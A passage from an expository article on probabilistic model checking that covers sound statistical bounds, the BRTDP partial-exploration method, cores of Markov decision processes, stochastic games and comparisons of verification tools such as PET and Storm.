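Most later methods sample the system, compute intervals for the transition probabilities, and derive bounds on the value. If the bounds are too far apart, they collect more samples and repeat the process. Kueffner and colleagues examined seven such methods and found that six use the full error probability δ in every round, which invalidates their correctness proofs. One of the six, a method for long-run average reward, comes from a 2022 paper that Křetínský co-wrote.

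If someone estimates a coin's probability of heads by computing a 90% confidence interval after 100 tosses and another after 200, they have two chances to be wrong, so the probability of at least one error can exceed 10%. For the standard kinds of interval, Kueffner and colleagues prove that a person who checks after every toss, forever, can be certain of eventually getting an interval that excludes the true probability. When a program stops once its interval is narrow enough, the data determine when it stops, so a guarantee for a number of samples fixed in advance does not apply. The result does not show whether any particular published interval was wrong.

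Ashok and colleagues avoided the error in their 2019 paper by allotting δ/2 to the first round, δ/4 to the second, and so on, although a bug in their code kept it from splitting δ properly. Halving is sound, but each round needs stronger evidence than the last. If the rounds are equally long, the evidence needed grows as fast as the number of samples, so the intervals never shrink to zero.

Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, an idea from the 1960s in which one error probability covers an infinite series of intervals. Their best methods build these from a kind of betting score, kept for each candidate value of the probability of heads. Before each toss, the program predicts the chance of heads from the earlier tosses. After the toss, it multiplies each candidate's score by the probability it had predicted for the outcome, divided by the outcome's probability under that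 candidate. If the candidate is the true value, the expected score stays at 1, and the chance that the score ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. With δ = 0.1, the program can discard any candidate whose score passes 10, and the remaining candidates form an interval that is valid after every toss.

The most successful version, ValueTest, applies such a test to the whole distribution over next states and directly bounds the weighted average used in each update. Because the bounds are valid after every sample, the program can update them during a run and use them to guide it, as in the 2014 method.

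Kueffner and colleagues compared 20 methods on grey-box benchmarks. They scored each method by how many times more samples it needed, on average, than the best method for each model. ValueTest scored 1.3, and their corrected version of the 2019 algorithm scored 50. They base their claim of a 50-fold average saving on the score of 50, but the ratio of the two scores is about 38. Much of the saving comes from dividing δ less wastefully. Replacing the halving schedule with a slower one and changing the size of the rounds cut the score from 22 to 6.8, with the same Hoeffding intervals and the same cycle of rounds.

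### Optimal strategies without a known minimum probability

All of these black-box guarantees depend on a lower bound on the transition probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) considers the case without one. A PAC guarantee is then impossible, but the paper proves that, with probability 1, its algorithm produces only optimal strategies after some finite stage.

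In stage j, the algorithm uses 1/2^j as its guess for the missing lower limit on transition probabilities, and also sets both ε and δ to 1/2^j. It then runs as many simulations as these settings require, using the cautious estimates of Ashok and colleagues. At some stage the guess falls below the true minimum, and from then on each stage has a valid PAC guarantee.

A finite MDP has only finitely many strategies that always take the same action in the same state, so there is a positive gap between the best value and the next best. Once ε is smaller than this gap, any such strategy within ε of optimal is exactly optimal. The robot reaches the site with probability 0.978 if it drives back south from B and 0.96 if it takes the slope. The gap is about 0.018, so ε is small enough at stage 6, where it equals 1/64. Later stages can still fail, but their error probabilities have a finite sum, so by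 the Borel–Cantelli lemma only finitely many of them fail, with probability 1.

The program cannot detect that it has reached this stage, because the stage depends on the minimum probability and the gap, which are both unknown. A user who stops the program therefore has no guarantee about the current strategy. The theorem also assumes enough simulations in each stage, and in the worst case the number needed grows exponentially with the number of states.

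In tests of the algorithm with practical changes on nine benchmarks, the strategies settled at a median of stage 2. On a model of the dining philosophers, a standard problem about processes that share resources, the bounds began to close only around stage 16, long after the program had found an optimal strategy.

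## How much exploration is saved, and extensions to other models

For their 2014 experiment, Brázdil and colleagues built BRTDP into PRISM and compared it with PRISM's fastest engine, which constructs the whole model and then runs value iteration on it. They used four existing models. In zeroconf, a device joining a network picks an address and checks whether another device already has it. In wlan, two wireless stations share a channel and their messages can collide. In firewire, connected devices break a tie. The mer model came from an earlier paper by two of the authors.

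BRTDP stopped when its bounds were 10^-6 apart, or 10^-8 for zeroconf, where the true probabilities are very small. The table gives times in seconds, averaged over 20 runs, for each of the three rules for picking the next state.

| Model | States | PRISM | Random | Largest gap | Round-robin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zeroconf | 5.5 million | 303.8 | 71.5 | 3.89 | 3.73 |
| wlan, small | 345,000 | 7.35 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
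| wlan, large | 5.0 million | 82.9 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| firewire | 19.2 million | 245.4 | 9.29 | 7.90 | 7.39 |
| mer, q = 0.9999 | 17.7 million | 157.7 | 10.9 | 2.82 | 6.80 |
| mer, q = 0.0001 | 17.7 million | 158.5 | 67.0 | 2.42 | 4.44 |

BRTDP with the largest-gap rule was 15 to 193 times as fast as PRISM on the 13 configurations tested. On average it visited about a thousandth of the states. PRISM took eleven times as long on the large version of the wlan model as on the small one, while BRTDP took just under half a second on both.

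The comparison slightly favoured PRISM, which used the unsafe stopping rule and so did not have to prove its answers accurate, although they were accurate on these models. But four models are a small sample. The authors included one of them, mer, which has a time limit, because it showed differences between the rules that were less visible on the other three. They did not test DQL.

### Rare events

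The two mer rows differ only in the probability q. When q falls from 0.9999 to 0.0001, the random rule takes 67.0 seconds instead of 10.9. To close the gap, the program must explore some states that can now be reached only through very unlikely transitions, which this rule seldom takes. The largest-gap rule does not depend on how unlikely a state is, and it takes less than 3 seconds in both cases.

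Unlikely events can save work or add to it, depending on the precision required. With ε = 10^-6, the method can ignore a region that the system enters with probability 10^-9. But distinguishing a failure probability of 10^-9 from one of 10^-8 requires a much smaller ε, so the method has to explore the unlikely states.

Statistical model checkers have techniques for rare events. Importance sampling, for example, makes rare transitions more frequent in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards. In the 2025 journal version, Brázdil and colleagues leave such refinements to future work.

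### Cores

BRTDP finds the states that matter for one particular query. In *Of Cores*, Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2019) looked for states that matter regardless of the query. They define an ε-core as a set of states for which the probability of ever leaving is less than ε under every strategy. Ignoring everything outside a core changes the maximum probability of reaching any target by less than ε, so an engineer can compute a core once and use it for many queries. If a set is not a core, the error is at least ε when the target consists of all the states outside it.

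Finding the smallest core is NP-complete, so Křetínský and Meggendorfer settle for a reasonably small one and find it by guided simulation. Their algorithm resembles BRTDP but needs only an upper bound, on the probability of reaching a state that it has not yet explored. This bound starts at 1, and when it falls below ε at the initial state, the explored states form a core. With ε = 10^-6 and a limit of 15 minutes, they obtained these results:

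| Model | States | States in core | Time to build full model | Time to find core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zeroconf | 4.7 million | 766 | 120 s | 1 s |
| brp, up to 100 retries | 26,423 | 1,442 | 1 s | 1 s |
| brp, up to 1,000 retries | 261,323 | 1,437 | 8 s | 1 s |
| airplane, one way | 10,208 | 6 | 1 s | under 1 s |
| airplane, return trips | 20,413 | none found | 1 s | over 15 min |
| wlan | 345,000 | 345,000 | 8.2 s | 74 s |

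The brp model describes a file transfer with a limited number of retries. Raising the limit enlarges the model but not the core, because the system reaches the added states only after a long series of failures.

The wlan result contrasts with that of BRTDP, which answered a query about a wlan model of the same size in 0.48 seconds. The difference arises because a core has to cover everything that any strategy is likely to reach, while a single query can sometimes be answered without exploring most of it. In a small example from Křetínský and Meggendorfer, one action reaches the target with probability 0.8 and otherwise hits a dead end. Another hits a dead end with probability 0.3 and otherwise enters an unexplored region. The second action can succeed with probability at most 0.7, so the maximum probability of reaching the target is 0.8 whatever the region contains. A core with ε below 0.7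 would still have to include part of that region.

In the conference version of their paper, they overlooked this possibility and claimed that nearly every query requires a core. They corrected the claim in the 2020 journal version. They report rarely seeing such shortcuts in their experiments, but the two wlan times suggest that a shortcut can save a lot of time.

### Which models allow large savings

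Křetínský and Meggendorfer also ran their program on 215 instances from the PRISM benchmark suite, where the savings were much smaller than the 2014 results might suggest. When the program finished both the core and the full model, the core contained 75% of the states on average. On 42% of the instances, the program built the full model but found no core in time, and on 7% it found a core but could not build the full model in time.

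Of the 20 model families in the suite, 14 showed no saving, counting failed searches as such. The core averaged 12% of the states for zeroconf, 23% for a version with a deadline, and 52% for the embedded family.

These figures come from a rule that weights each possible next state by its probability times its upper bound, much as McMahan and colleagues had proposed. The largest-gap rule, which did very well in 2014, gave no saving on the embedded models. With the purely random rule, the share of instances on which the program could build the full model but found no core rose from 42% to 61%.

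Large savings require a model where many states can be reached only through unlikely events, such as lost messages, sensor noise or hardware faults. Most models in the suite, however, are abstract protocols that are large mainly because several processes can take their steps in many different orders. The order is a choice, and a core has to allow for every choice. These models have few random steps, whose outcomes usually have sizeable probabilities. In csma, a model of a shared communication channel, the smallest probability is around 1/10. Křetínský and Meggendorfer expect better results on biological and chemical models, where chance plays a larger part.

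If a model consists of a single end component, its only core is the whole model, because a strategy can eventually visit every state, even if a visit is unlikely at any given moment.

The airplane with return trips comes close to this case. On each round trip, cosmic radiation has a chance of 10^-10 of flipping a critical bit and sending the system into a complicated recovery procedure. If the plane flies forever, this eventually happens, so the recovery states belong to the core. But the simulation rarely reaches them, and when it does, each update passes only a tiny part of the new information back to the start. Ordinary value iteration is just as slow on this model.

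Such models are easier to handle when the number of steps is limited. An n-step core is a set of states that the system leaves within n steps with probability less than ε. For wlan, a 100-step core has 35,998 states, about a tenth of the model. Křetínský and Meggendorfer found that the probability of leaving this core over longer periods levelled off at about 0.017 and was still at that level after 10,000 steps. This tenth of the model therefore describes most of the system's long-run behaviour.

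They used the same idea to extrapolate on cyclin, a model of the cell cycle with 431,101 states. A 200-step core with ε = 0.001 had only 7,769 states. From it they obtained accurate bounds on a 1,000-step query in 3 seconds, compared with 62 seconds for the full model. Beyond 200 steps, the bounds are not guaranteed to be close together, but they remain correct, and the user can see how far apart they are.

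### Long-run averages and continuous time

In 2017 Pranav Ashok, Krishnendu Chatterjee, Przemysław Daca, Křetínský and Meggendorfer extended the method to long-run average reward, which engineers use to measure quantities such as average response time. Every run of an MDP eventually stays in some end component, and the rewards it collects there determine its average. The program must therefore compute the best average achievable inside each component before treating the component as a single state.

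The problem is then one of reachability again. For each end component, the program multiplies the average reward earned there by the probability of staying there forever, and it maximises the sum of these products. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, staying in a component with an average reward of 0.4 counts the same as reaching a goal with probability 0.4. The user also has to supply lower and upper limits on the rewards, because the program needs starting bounds for unexplored states.

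In 2018, Ashok, Yuliya Butkova, Holger Hermanns and Křetínský extended the method to continuous time, where the system waits for a random period in each state before moving on. For purely random systems of this kind, the program of Křetínský and Meggendorfer first converts the model to discrete steps. If the question is only whether the system ever reaches a target, the program can drop the waiting times because they don't affect the answer. If time matters, the program uses uniformisation, which makes the system take steps at the same average rate in every state. In states that the system leaves more slowly, these steps often lead back to the same state.

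### Games, where collapsing fails

Stochastic games required a larger change. In these models, a player called Maximizer chooses the actions in some states and tries to reach the target, while Minimizer chooses in the other states and tries to prevent this. Collapsing an end component is correct in an MDP because a single decision-maker can steer from any state in it to any other. In a game, Minimizer may be able to prevent this, so two states in the same component can have different values.

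Suppose Maximizer controls state s and Minimizer controls state p. From s, Maximizer can move to p or take an exit that reaches the target with probability 0.4. From p, Minimizer can move back to s or take an exit that reaches the target with probability 0.1. Both players take their exits, so s has value 0.4 and p has value 0.1, and a single merged state could not have both values.

If Minimizer's exit instead reaches the target with probability 0.9, Minimizer does better by always returning to s, and Maximizer can get no more than 0.4. But U(p) is the smaller of 0.9 and U(s), and U(s) is the larger of 0.4 and U(p), so both bounds drop from 1 to 0.9 and stay there however often the program updates them.

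Edon Kelmendi, Julia Krämer, Křetínský and Maximilian Weininger solved this problem in 2018 by lowering, or "deflating", the upper bounds while keeping the states separate. The program fixes Minimizer's choices according to the current estimates and looks for regions in which Maximizer could then stay forever. Maximizer can reach the target only by leaving such a region, so the program lowers the upper bounds there to that of Maximizer's best exit. In the example, this lowers both upper bounds to 0.4. Minimizer's apparent best choices change with the estimates, so the program has to search for these regions repeatedly.

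Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Weininger extended this treatment to other objectives in 2023. Their algorithm compares the value a player can get by staying in a region forever with the value of leaving it by the best exit. Meggendorfer and Weininger summarise and implement the algorithm in *Playing Games with your PET* (2024).

In one of their examples, the aim is a high long-run average. A state has a loop that earns 4 per step and an exit worth at most 5, and its upper bound starts at 10. Ordinary updates leave the bound at 10 because the loop leads back to a state whose bound is 10. Deflating lowers it to 5, the larger of the values for staying and leaving. The lower bounds in Minimizer's states can get stuck in the same way, and the program raises, or "inflates", them to the smaller of the two values. For reachability, staying outside the target is worth 0, so this method gives the 2018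 rule.

Meggendorfer and Weininger combined this algorithm with guided simulation. A simulation could circle forever inside a region whose bounds the program has already deflated, so when it enters one, it jumps to the exit that determined the new bound. If one player controls a whole end component, the program still collapses it, as in an MDP. While proving that their algorithm terminates, they found and corrected an error in the rule that guided simulations in the earlier work on games.

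### Comparisons with other tools

The method has been used in all three rounds of QComp, a friendly comparison of verification tools that publishes measurements but no overall ranking. Křetínský entered the tool PRISM-TUMheuristics in 2019, with the 2014 paper as its reference. According to Hahn, Hartmanns and colleagues in *The 2019 Comparison of Tools for the Analysis of Quantitative Formal Models*, it was one of nine entries and was more specialised than the other model checkers because it concentrated on reachability without a time limit.

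The 2019 competition rules did not suit the tool, because they let others use plain value iteration with the unsafe stopping rule as long as their results turned out to be within 0.1% of the known answers. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues concede in *On Correctness, Precision, and Performance in Quantitative Verification* that this put tools with slower but guaranteed algorithms at a disadvantage, "essentially penalised for producing correct results". For the 2020 round, the organisers set up separate tracks for different kinds of guarantee. The tool, by then called PET (Partial Exploration Tool), was one of four in the track that required a guaranteed relative error of at most 10^-6.

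The 2023 round tested long-run average reward on 20 MDPs. Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues (2024) report in *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* that Storm, which built the full models, was faster than PET on 19 of them. On a consensus protocol with 104,576 states, Storm took 4.83 seconds and PET took 4,505. PET was faster only on a mer model with 119,305 states, where it needed to explore only a very small part. It took 41.5 seconds and Storm took 41.8. Many of the 20 models had fewer than 10,000 states, so partial exploration could save little.

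PET did better on stochastic games. Among the methods that guaranteed their precision, it was the fastest on nearly every model. On a game with 1.4 million states, it finished in 57.5 seconds, while its three competitors all exceeded the ten-minute limit. These results are not evidence for or against partial exploration, however, because PET explored the games completely. Andriushchenko and colleagues attributed its lead to engineering, since one competitor used the same algorithm, programming language and code for building models.

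Meggendorfer and Weininger tested partial exploration more directly in 2024 with a new version, PET2. They compared it with Storm's own partial-exploration mode, with a limit of 60 seconds per problem. PET2 took about three times as long as Storm on the 27 problems that both solved, but it solved another 29 on which Storm ran out of time. Storm solved only one that PET2 could not. Meggendorfer and Weininger suspect that Storm's version lacks some of PET2's optimisations.

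PET2 can also explore a model completely. Partial exploration was about ten times as fast as complete exploration on some models and about ten times as slow on others. The number of states was a poor predictor of solving time. PET2 solved some models with millions of states within a minute, but no method based on value iteration solved a chain of fewer than a hundred states, of the kind Haddad and Monmege designed.

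Meggendorfer and Weininger warn that the usual benchmarks are too simple to show the benefit of more elaborate techniques. PET2 solved 43 of the 114 reachability problems by analysing the graph of states alone, without ever updating the bounds.

They also found wrong answers from tools without guarantees. The games solver Tempest was wrong in 6 of the 13 cases with a known answer, and in one it returned 0.0003 instead of 0.481. PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM, also gave 6 wrong answers, but none was off by more than twice the permitted error. The first version of PET gave 5 wrong answers because of two programming errors that its developers have since fixed.

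### Reception

Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, counted 125 citations of the 2014 paper in April 2026. The pair of bounds, an idea the paper shares with work by Haddad and Monmege, spread furthest. According to Meggendorfer and Weininger, practically all the major model checkers now offer a version of value iteration for MDPs with sound bounds. Far fewer offer guided partial exploration. When Meggendorfer and Weininger compared tools in 2024, the only competitor they found for PET was Storm.
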